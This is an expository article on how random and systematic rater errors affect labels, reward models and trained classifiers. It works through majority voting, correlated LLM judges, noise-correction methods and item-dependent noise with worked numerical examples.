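# Random and Systematic Rater Error, and What Trained Models Learn from Each

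## What separates a random rater error from a systematic one?

Rater error is the mismatch between the label or score a rater gives an item and the correct one. A *rater* is anyone who supplies such a judgment, including a model that stands in for a person. An *item* is what the rater judges, such as an image, a question, or a model's answer. Its *true label* is the correct one, even if nobody knows it, and a dataset's *error rate* is the share of its labels that are wrong. Rater error matters in machine learning because many models learn from human judgments. People sort images into classes, mark statements true or false, or pick the better of two answers, and a training algorithm adjusts a model to fit their choices.

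Random and systematic errors differ in how they are distributed across items, which the error rate doesn't show. The probability of a *random error* depends only on the item's true label. A *systematic error* depends on other features of the item, so it recurs, and somebody who knew those features could predict it. Random errors can still be more common for one label than another. Suppose raters miss a fifth of all spam emails but flag only one good email in fifty. These errors are random if all emails with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabeled. They are systematic if raters mostly miss spam with good grammar.

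*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), a paper on the statistics of hand-coded texts, treats raters' errors as independent only if they come from slips and inattention rather than from biases related to what the text contains. *Averaging Bias* (2026) models a rater whose error is systematic. The rater should accept a text only if every part of it is faithful to its source, but accepts it once enough of the parts are. This rater judges flawless and badly unfaithful texts correctly but always accepts a text with one fabricated part.

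### How judgments train a model

In the simplest kind of training, the model learns to imitate the labels it is given. Each training example pairs an item with a label. The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the recorded one. For a chatbot, the "label" can be a whole answer that a person wrote. The algorithm has no access to the true label, so it adjusts the parameters toward a wrong label in the same way as toward a right one.

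Ratings can also serve as a measure of quality. Writing a good answer is slow and comparing two is quick, so developers collect comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them, a model that scores outputs. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two parts: a reward model turns people's rankings into a number, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual way to fit the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

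P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes how the developers trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on pairwise human preferences in this way.

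*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model's score represents whatever the raters were responding to when they chose. Suppose many raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and 30% of them choose the wrong one through random error. The right answer's fitted score is then higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is a smaller lead than careful raters would produce but still favors the right answer. Now suppose the error is systematic, and 60% of the raters share a false belief that makes the wrong answer look better. The wrong answer then leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that lead more precise.

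### What averaging removes

Take numerical scores first. Write a rater's score for an item as θ + b + e, where θ is the score the item deserves, b is the amount by which raters are off on average (the *bias*), and e is a scatter that averages to zero and has variance σ². Squaring the error b + e and taking the average gives b² + σ², because the cross-term 2be averages to zero. So

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

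If n raters have the same bias b and variance σ², and their random errors are independent, their average still has bias b, but its variance falls to σ²/n. The mean squared error of the average is therefore b² + σ²/n. Say an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and raters give it 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for one rater, 2 for the average of four, and 1.04 for the average of a hundred, and adding more raters can't bring it below the squared bias of 1.

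The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, calls this equation trivial and extremely important, since it puts scatter on the same footing as bias. Kahneman's "noise" is mainly variation between people who do the same job, such as judges who hand out very different sentences for the same crime. This usage shows that the split between bias and variance depends on whom one averages over. A harsh judge is consistently harsh, but for a defendant who is assigned a judge at random, that harshness is a matter of luck. Similarly, averaging ten ratings from one harsh rater leaves the harshness in place, while averaging over ten raters from a varied pool makes it part of the scatter, which averaging reduces.

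Labels such as "true" and "false" can't be averaged, so projects that collect several per item often take a majority vote. If five independent raters each have a 70% chance of being right, the probability that three, four or all five are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so the majority is more accurate than a single rater. But suppose 60% of the people in the pool get an item wrong because they share a misconception, and everyone else gets it right. Each rater drawn from that pool has a 40% chance of being right, and a majority of five has only a 31.7% chance, so voting makes the label less accurate.

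| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if 60% share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 101 | above 99.99% | about 2% |

The raters in the last column are just as independent as the others. The only difference is that each rater's chance of a right answer is below one half, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, whereas it would make the majority more likely to be right if that chance were above one half.

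### What the word "systematic" covers

People use the word for at least three situations, and extra raters help in some of them far more than in others.

A bias can be specific to one rater. Psychometrics, the statistics of tests and exams, has a long catalogue of these *rater effects*, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people who rate AI outputs. Severe raters give lower scores than their colleagues to work of the same quality, and lenient raters give higher ones. Central raters keep to the middle of the scale, say 3 to 5 out of 7, which makes outputs look more alike than they are. In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be given separately. The paper estimates such effects with a model in which the log-odds of a rating moving up one step equal the quality of the output,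 minus the strictness of the criterion, minus the severity of the rater, minus a threshold for that step on that rater's personal scale.

This kind of severity belongs to the rater, not the item. If items are assigned to raters at random, it behaves like random error and averages out across a varied pool. It distorts the results when the assignment is uneven or the pool is small. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 15 trained raters' scores for summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, and many had only one rater. On the raw averages, an older supervised model ranked above the other models. After adjustment for severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both it and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by an unusually harsh rater who favoured the middle of the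 scale. The ranking is shaky evidence, because they could not estimate a joint statistical model and had to fit one to each source separately, and they call the work a proof of concept. The differences between raters are clearer. Even so, such a model measures severity only relative to the other raters, so it would mistake a leniency shared by all 15 for higher quality in the summaries.

Errors can also increase with the difficulty of the item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement, like answering a survey, and divides label error into item difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. It adds a separate term for defensible differences in how raters read an item. The researchers tested this scheme on 500 sentence pairs, using four raters' judgements of whether the second sentence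 follows from the first. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, while sentence length and shared vocabulary made hardly any difference. The ninefold figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of the labels themselves.

Chew and colleagues also found that whether errors vary more by item or by rater depends on how an error is defined. When they counted disagreements with the consensus label as errors, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). When they instead counted only labels that the same rater rejected on review two months later, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between raters rose to 1.19. Some of the apparent difficulty of items therefore comes from raters consistently interpreting them in different ways.

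Errors that come only from an item's difficulty can be harmless. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, consider raters whose uncertainty matches the real odds. If an item's visible features make it 80% likely to belong to class A, the rater says A with probability 0.8. Errors then cluster at the border between the classes, where the chance of an error approaches 50%. But the features and the faulty labels have the same joint distribution as the features and the true labels, so a classifier fitted to either set of labels has the same expected error rate. In their simulated example of 500 points from two overlapping bell curves, 24% of the labels were wrong, nearly all of them close to the border. The condition is strict. It fails if raters favor one class on the hard items, and the damage is much greater once the wrong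 label becomes the more likely one for an item.

That last situation is the shared misconception, the trap item in the table. *Jury Theorems*, by the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, analyses it for voters. The classical result, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, is that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two premises do not hold together. If everything the voters have in common is held fixed, including their evidence, their votes become independent, but on some problems the evidence misleads most of them, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera. If we instead average over many problems, each voter is again right more than half the time, but their errors correlate because a misleading problem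 causes many of them to err at once.

A weaker theorem still holds. If favourable problems are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones, larger groups do better, but their accuracy levels off short of certainty. Accuracy on a mixed batch of labels levels off in the same way. If 80% of items are ordinary and each rater gets those right 70% of the time, and the other 20% are traps like the one above, a single rater is right on 64% of the batch, a majority of five on 73%, and a majority of 101 on about 80%. Adding more raters beyond that barely changes accuracy.

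### What agreement is worth

Projects that collect labels seldom know the true ones, so they report how well raters agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label and Pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. Because kappa is calculated without true labels, it measures only consistency. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement statistics, distinguishes consistency from validity, which is whether raters are measuring the right thing. Biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can tight deadlines that lead everyone to take the same shortcut. James adds that a uniform group of experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share.

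If an item has two possible answers and each rater is right with probability p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5% whether p is 0.95 or 0.05, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. Kahneman advises organisations to run a "noise audit", in which staff all judge the same realistic case. The spread of their answers reveals the noise without anyone knowing the correct answer, but measuring the bias requires the correct answer or a good substitute for it.

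With trusted labels in hand one can work out how much a panel's agreement is worth. Dependent sources carry as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established for numerical estimates. For k raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what independence would give, so the panel is worth

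k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters, and never more than 1/ρ, however large it grows.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models, from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3, which judged 1,000 sentence pairs of the kind that Chew and colleagues used. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. To estimate this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels by how much humans disagreed on them and calculated how accurate the panel would have been if its errors were independent within each level. Its accuracy would have been about 94%, but was actually 72%. Human disagreement may be a poor guide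 to what is hard for a model, but much of the remaining gap looks like shared misconception, since in half of the cases where all nine models erred, they marked a contradiction where there was none.

Human panels of ten were equivalent to 4 to 5.8 independent raters. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people had given each pair, so the simulated raters were independent given the pair. All of their correlation came from the items, as expected from Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument. But Kohli treated the majority label from those same hundred people as correct, so a misconception that most of them held would have counted as the truth. The consensus labels in Chew and colleagues' study have the same problem.

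Accurate raters can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared answers from three leading models by different developers with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A group of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was less accurate. On the same items, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three leading models.

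## Why do random errors average out, and at what cost?

A panel of raters cancels random errors by voting on the same item. A model can also cancel them during training, even if each item has only one label, because it pools items that look alike. Suppose a thousand spam emails share the same features and have one label each, and raters mislabel 30% of them at random. About 700 labels will still be correct, so a model that fits these labels will classify all the emails as spam.

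### Two classes

Take a task with labels 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that an item with certain features has true label 1. Raters flip each label with probability r, whatever the item. A recorded 1 can arise in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and the rater gets it right, which has probability p(1 − r), or the true label is 0 and the rater flips it, which has probability (1 − p)r. The probability of a recorded 1 is therefore

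q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

When r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. This means the more likely true label is also the more likely recorded label. A model that learns the recorded probabilities accurately will therefore choose the same label for each item as a model trained on true labels. For example, at r = 0.3, p = 0.9 becomes q = 0.66 and p = 0.1 becomes q = 0.34. At r = 0.5, every item has q = 0.5 and the recorded labels give no information about the true ones.

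Random errors shrink the better label's lead, so chance can more easily hide it. Suppose 60% of the items of some kind have true label 1, a lead of 10 percentage points over one half. Random flips at a rate of r = 0.3 reduce that lead to 4 points. In a sample of n labels, the share of 1s varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. With 100 true labels, the standard deviation is 5 points, half the lead. Reducing it to half of the 4-point lead takes 625 noisy labels, 6.25 times as many. In general, flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2r, and the standard deviation falls only with the square root of n, so the number of labels must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r)².

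| Error rate r | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, as a multiple of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

This model of errors comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), whose running example is a customs official learning to spot smugglers. The official searches every traveller for a while and then picks a rule from a list of N candidates, one of which is right. If the searches are never wrong, one counterexample is enough to discard a rule. The official then needs ln(N/δ)/ε searches to find, with probability 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of travellers. With 1,000 rules, ε = 20% and δ = 2%, that is 55 searches.

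Now suppose that some searches give the wrong answer at random, because the official overlooks a stash or somebody has hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. Even the right rule will conflict with some of the results, so the official has to count conflicts instead. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers conflicts with a share

d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r)

of the results. At r = 0.3, the right rule conflicts with 30% of them and a rule that is wrong about a fifth of travellers conflicts with 38%. With enough searches, the rule with the fewest conflicts is almost certainly a good one. Because a single counterexample has lost its force, the multiple in a clear-cut task like this can be up to about twice what the table gives, but it grows with r in much the same way.

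The official doesn't need to know r beforehand, since the lowest conflict rate among the rules on the list estimates it. This works because the list contains the right rule and every traveller has the same chance of being misclassified. If that chance varies by traveller, a wrong rule may have the fewest conflicts. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest conflicts can require too much computation to be feasible, even for very simple logical rules, though they found a fast method for one important class.

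Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that the number of labels any method needs must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², even if the method is given the exact error rate r. They compared the information a learner needs with the information its labels can supply. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and random flips at r = 0.3 reduce that to at most 0.12 of a bit.

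With random flips, then, a model given enough data can reach any accuracy that true labels would allow. But *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that if an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, the error rate of any learning algorithm essentially cannot fall below the share of corrupted examples, however much data it has.

### More than two classes

When there are many classes, errors can spread over many wrong labels, and the right one can stay in front even if most labels are wrong. Suppose a rater errs with probability r and is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong labels. If p is the true probability of a class, its recorded probability is

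q = (1 − rK/(K − 1))p + r/(K − 1).

The factor in front of p is positive as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. If raters choosing among ten classes are wrong 80% of the time, an unambiguous item still gets its true label 20% of the time and each wrong label only 8.9% of the time.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that a neural network trained on labels whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes approaches the lowest error rate that the items' features allow, with no correction for the noise. The proof assumes that the network's estimates converge to the probabilities of the recorded labels as the data grow, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset of a particular size. In their experiments on two sets of images with ten classes each, accuracy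 fell very slowly until close to 90% of the labels were wrong. When they allowed only one possible wrong label for each class, that limit dropped to 50%, because only two labels competed for each image.

### When one class attracts more errors

Random errors can still favor one class, and then they don't simply cancel. Let a be the probability that a rater labels a true 1 as 0, and b the probability that a rater labels a true 0 as 1. The same reasoning as before gives

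q = (1 − a − b)p + b.

The labels are informative as long as a + b is below 1, but q now crosses one half at a different value of p. Raters who miss a fifth of all spam and flag one good email in fifty have a = 0.2 and b = 0.02, so q = 0.78p + 0.02, which is above one half only if p is above about 0.615. A model that imitates these raters perfectly will pass emails that are 55% or 60% likely to be spam, and more labels of the same kind won't change that. The model is still right on clear-cut emails, because raters catch 80% of obvious spam. If they caught only 40% and never flagged a good email, q would be at most 0.4 and the model would never call anything spam.

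*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gave two corrections for raters whose a and b are known. The simpler one weights each mistake in training by (1 + a − b)/2 if the item is labelled 1 and by (1 − a + b)/2 if it is labelled 0. For the spam raters the weights are 0.59 and 0.41. Missing a "spam" label counts more than missing a "good" label because a "good" label is more likely to be wrong. With these weights the model classifies an email as spam once q passes 0.41, which happens exactly when p passes one half.

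The other correction changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L₁ be the loss that the model's answer would incur if the email were truly spam, and L₀ the loss if it were good. For an email labelled spam, the corrected loss is

[(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b),

and for an email labelled good it is

[(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b).

In the example, the corrected losses are about 1.26L₁ − 0.26L₀ for a spam label and 1.03L₀ − 0.03L₁ for a good label. Raters label a true spam email as spam 80% of the time and as good 20% of the time, and averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives L₁, the loss under the true label. The same holds for good emails and L₀. Natarajan and colleagues derived the formulas by solving these two conditions. The drawback is that dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies the scatter, increasingly so as the labels get worse.

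Correction methods were tested by flipping labels in several datasets and measuring accuracy against the true labels. On a two-dimensional dataset that no classifier can separate perfectly, a standard classifier was 90.8% accurate with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 88.5% with 40% flipped. Both classes had the same flip rate, so they needed equal weights and the standard classifier needed no correction.

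In practice, the flip rates a and b are unknown. Natarajan and colleagues tried different values and kept those that did best on held-out data, but the held-out labels were noisy too. That makes held-out accuracy a weak guide, since a classifier that shares the raters' bias will agree with their labels most often. However, when they deliberately used wrong flip rates in the corrected loss, accuracy mostly stayed close to what the right rates gave, though it declined as the rates got further off. If the noise is left uncorrected, a model trained on the spam raters' labels could make up to 60% more errors than the best possible classifier, even with unlimited data, according to a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote for two classes.

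### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Real networks came close to these theoretical limits. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each clean example. This kept the clean set the same size as noise increased. Earlier experiments had mostly replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels.

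The easiest task was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so with 100 random labels per clean one, 10.9% of the labels were right and each wrong digit accounted for 9.9%. A small convolutional network, the standard type for images, still classified 91% of the test images correctly, while a perceptron, which has only one layer, classified 40% correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, with five random labels per clean one, an 18-layer network's top five predictions included the right answer for 70% of images. Larger networks generally lost less accuracy.

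The noise raised the amount of data needed. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the dataset grew from 22,000 to 510,000 labels, a 23-fold increase. Over the same range, the right label's lead over each wrong one fell from 1/11 to 1/51. If the total number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, as in the two-class case, the increase should be about 21-fold, which is close to the observed figure. Accuracy was poor below a critical amount of clean data, and above it soon levelled off at about the same value regardless of the noise.

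Rolnick and colleagues traced the tolerance to the way networks train. The algorithm computes an adjustment for each example in a batch, 128 examples in most of their experiments, and applies the average. Random labels produce adjustments in conflicting directions, which largely cancel, while the slight surplus of right labels keeps pushing the network the same way. As this explanation predicts, larger batches made the network more robust, and noisier data required smaller steps because less of each averaged adjustment was signal. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as the noise increased.

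The design might have made the task too easy, because the random labels went to the same images as the clean ones. A single digit could appear dozens of times under contradictory labels. No network can fit all of those, so the best it can do is learn their proportions, much as if many raters had labelled each image. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 2,500 clean labels by putting the random labels on new images instead, and the results were practically the same.

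They also tried errors that favor particular wrong answers. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made one wrong digit increasingly common for each true digit, until it was as common as the right one. Across three versions, the wrong digit was the one a network most easily confuses with the true digit, the one it least often confuses with it, or one chosen at random. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right label, and the choice of digit made little difference. These errors still count as random because they depend only on the true digit. How far the result applies to human ratings is disputed.

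Rolnick and colleagues add that clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones, and that researchers still need a test set vetted by experts. A perfect classifier would have matched only 11% of the training labels, so without such a test set nobody could have known that the network was right 91% of the time.

### Where the averaging fails

Random errors average out only if the model pools similar items, and a model flexible enough to treat each item separately may not. For example, a classifier might copy the label of the most similar training item. If raters flip 30% of the labels, its answer is wrong 30% of the time, even where the true label is obvious. If it instead takes a majority vote among many similar items with the same true label, the errors cancel as they do in a panel of raters.

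A large neural network can act like the copying classifier, because it has enough capacity to fit even completely random labels. If it memorises its training labels, it reproduces the wrong ones along with the right. According to earlier work cited by Priebe and colleagues, the correctly labelled examples dominate the adjustments early in training, and the network learns the general pattern. Once it fits those examples well, they cause little further adjustment, and the mislabelled examples, whose labels it doesn't yet predict, begin to dominate. Stopping early or penalising large parameters can keep the network from reaching that stage. Priebe and colleagues' own theorem covers some networks with more parameters than training examples, but only with suitable choices of starting values, step size and number of steps. A large network may therefore avoid memorising wrong labels, but a developer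 can't assume that it will.

In a small dataset, an item may also have too few neighbors to outweigh a wrong label. One dataset used by Natarajan and colleagues has 270 heart patients and 13 features. Their corrected loss gave 83% accuracy when a fifth of the labels in each class were flipped, but only 57% when two fifths were. Always guessing the more common class would give about 56%. By the square law, the second condition needs nine times as many labels as the first, but the dataset had no more patients to label.

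The guarantee also requires a model that can represent the recorded probabilities. A simple model, such as one that can only draw a straight line between the classes, often can't, so it fits some items at the expense of others, and noise can change which trade-off fits best. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a result by Long and Servedio that even uniform flips can leave such classifiers little better than guessing when they are trained in the usual way. This is a worst-case result, though, and the straight-line classifier of Natarajan and colleagues was right 98.5% of the time on points that a line can separate, even with 40% of the labels flipped.

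Even when the model picks the right label, its probabilities are off. If it has learned from labels with an error rate of r = 0.2, it gives a probability of 80% to a label of 1 that is certain to be right, and 20% to one that is certain to be wrong. This is harmless if one only needs to know which label is more likely. But a hospital that used the model to call back every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 10% would call everyone, since the model's probabilities never fall below 20%. Menon and colleagues showed that the true probability p exceeds a cut-off t exactly when the probability q learned from the recorded labels exceeds t + r(1 − 2t), which is 26% for the hospital. Only a cut-off of one half stays the same, so adjusting any other requires knowing the error rate. If r is known, one can also recover the true probability directly, with p = (q − r)/(1 − 2r). Random errors distort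 a reward model in the same way, by shrinking the lead it gives a right answer.

### A formula that beat the clinicians it copied

Psychologists saw the benefit of averaging in studies of expert judgment long before neural networks. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* recounts that by 1954 Paul Meehl had reviewed studies in which formulas fitted to real outcomes predicted better than trained clinicians did by intuition. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could still beat a clinician if it was fitted to that clinician's own judgments instead of the real outcomes.

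Goldberg reanalysed data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the questionnaire profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated on an 11-step scale how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched their ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's output with the patients' actual diagnoses.

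The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases, but the margin was small. The formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings. Formulas fitted to a tenth of the profiles were still more accurate than 72% of the psychologists on the rest, so the advantage didn't come from testing a formula on the profiles it was fitted to. The advantage varied by clinic, and in one of the seven groups of patients the psychologists did noticeably better than their formulas.

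A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula removes that scatter because it gives the same profile the same score every time. But it also loses any good judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something different in combination. Goldberg derived an equation that separates the two effects. With the average values from the study, removing the departures from a consistent weighting raised the correlation by about 0.07, and losing the finer judgment lowered it by a little under 0.05. A more flexible model might keep some of that judgment.

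Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, because averaging over so many people had already removed most of the scatter and left little for the formula to remove. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached 0.46. The difference between 0.33 and 0.46 comes entirely from the weights, since both formulas are perfectly consistent and use the same scores. So even as a group, the psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and the formula fitted to their averages reproduced those weights. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information and weight it improperly, a formula that simulates them will do so too.

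## What happens when the chance of error depends on the item?

People mislabel blurry X-rays more often than sharp ones (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). This is an example of item-dependent noise, in which the probability of a wrong label varies from item to item. The usual noise models instead give every item of a class the same chance of error (*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, 2026). When that chance varies, some items can have more wrong labels than right ones even though most labels in the dataset are right.

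### The threshold at one half

Take two labels, 0 and 1, and suppose raters flip the label of item x with probability r(x), whichever label is true. The algebra for uniform flips now applies to each item separately. If p(x) is the probability that the true label is 1 and q(x) the probability that the recorded label is 1, then

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2r(x))(p(x) − ½).

Where the chance of error r(x) is below one half, the more likely true label is also the one more likely to be recorded, as with uniform flips. Where r(x) is above one half, the factor 1 − 2r(x) is negative and the other label is more likely to be recorded. The classifier that matches the recorded labels most often therefore predicts the more likely true label only on items where r(x) is below one half. Training pushes a model toward this classifier because it uses only the recorded labels.

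Difficulty alone can't raise an item's chance of error above the 50% threshold. Suppose a rater knows the answer with probability k and otherwise tosses a coin. The rater then errs with probability (1 − k)/2, which is 5% for k = 0.9, 45% for k = 0.1, and never more than 50%. For most raters to be wrong, something has to bias them toward the wrong answer, such as a shared misconception or a photograph whose subject looks like something else.

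### Easy and hard items

Suppose every item has a definite true answer, and 80% of the items are easy and 20% are hard. Raters mislabel easy items 10% of the time and hard items 60% of the time. The overall share of wrong labels is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

A learner that has unlimited labels and can tell easy items from hard ones will learn the right answers to the easy items, where 90% of the labels are right, and the wrong answers to the hard items, where only 40% are right. It ends up 80% accurate and wrong on every hard item. If the raters had instead erred on 20% of the labels for every item, the learner would have become fully accurate.

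| Error rate on easy items | Error rate on hard items | Wrong labels overall | Accuracy with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 13.75% | 45% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

In the middle row, raters do much worse on hard items than on easy ones, but they are still right more often than wrong. By the square law for random flips, learning from these labels instead of all-correct ones takes about twice as many labels for the easy items and a hundred times as many for the hard items. The learner learns the easy items early and the hard ones late.

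In the bottom row, each label for a hard item has a 40% chance of being right, as in the earlier case of raters who share a misconception, so pooling more labels of the same kind makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Guarantees below the threshold

Menon and colleagues proved that labels like those in the middle row lead to the truth in general. They require that the chance of a flip depends only on the item and not on its true label, and that it never exceeds some maximum r_max below one half. The learner must also have a rich enough set of classifiers to choose from, so that it can get as close as it likes to the best predictor of the recorded labels. Define a classifier's *regret* as the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. Then

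regret on true labels ≤ (regret on recorded labels) / (1 − 2r_max).

The reason is that picking the less likely label for an item raises a classifier's chance of a mistake by |2p(x) − 1| on the true labels and by |2q(x) − 1| on the recorded ones. By the equation above, the increase on the recorded labels is 1 − 2r(x) times the increase on the true labels, and that factor is at least 1 − 2r_max. If r_max is 45%, a classifier whose error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best on recorded labels is within 10 points of the best on true ones. As the data grow, both gaps from the best error rate shrink to zero, and training does not require r(x).

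An argument in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) makes the result less surprising. A learner like Angluin and Laird's customs official picks the rule with the fewest conflicts from a finite list that contains the right one. An adversary gets a chance to flip each label with probability r_max but may decline. If the adversary never declines, the flips are ordinary random ones. Compared with that case, each declined flip leaves a label correct, which removes one conflict from the right rule's count and at most one from any wrong rule's count, so declining never shrinks the right rule's lead.

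Raters whose error rates vary between items but stay below r_max are no harder to learn from than raters who err at the rate r_max on every item. They act like an adversary who can corrupt labels but chooses to do so less often on easy items.

The guarantee weakens as r_max approaches one half. Diochnos describes a looser model, Tsybakov noise, in which the chance of error may come arbitrarily close to one half for some items, as long as there are few of them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved a guarantee for a similar condition. If the share of items with 1 − 2r(x) below a small value κ is at most proportional to κ, the guaranteed excess error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving it takes sixteen times as many labels, compared with four times as many under the square-root rate they proved for items whose chance of error stays a fixed distance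 below one half.

When training data is limited, errors that depend on the item can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Menon and colleagues took images of handwritten sixes and sevens that a weighted sum of the pixels separates cleanly, and flipped labels with a probability close to one half near the dividing line and lower further away. A linear classifier was 98.7% accurate on clean test labels after 16% of the training labels had flipped, 94.5% after 30%, and 68.7% after 45%. With 45% flipped, a method designed for this kind of noise reached 80.9%. No digit's flip probability exceeded one half, so each label was still more likely to be right than wrong, but with so many probabilities close to one half, the sample was too small to show the correct pattern reliably.

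Item-dependent errors disrupt the ranking of items more easily than the choice of a label. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of disease and a sharp scan that raters never misread, while another has a 10% chance and a blurred scan that they misread 30% of the time. The probability of a positive recorded label, q, is 0.2 for the first patient and 0.34 for the second, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would rank the second patient as more likely to have the disease. Uniform flips can't reverse the order like this. Menon and colleagues proved that item-dependent flips can't either if they become more common as p(x) approaches one half from either side, with a further condition when the rates for the two true labels differ. Errors that become more common as items become more ambiguous therefore preserve the ranking, but errors from another source, such as a blurred scan,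 may not.

### When errors also favor one label

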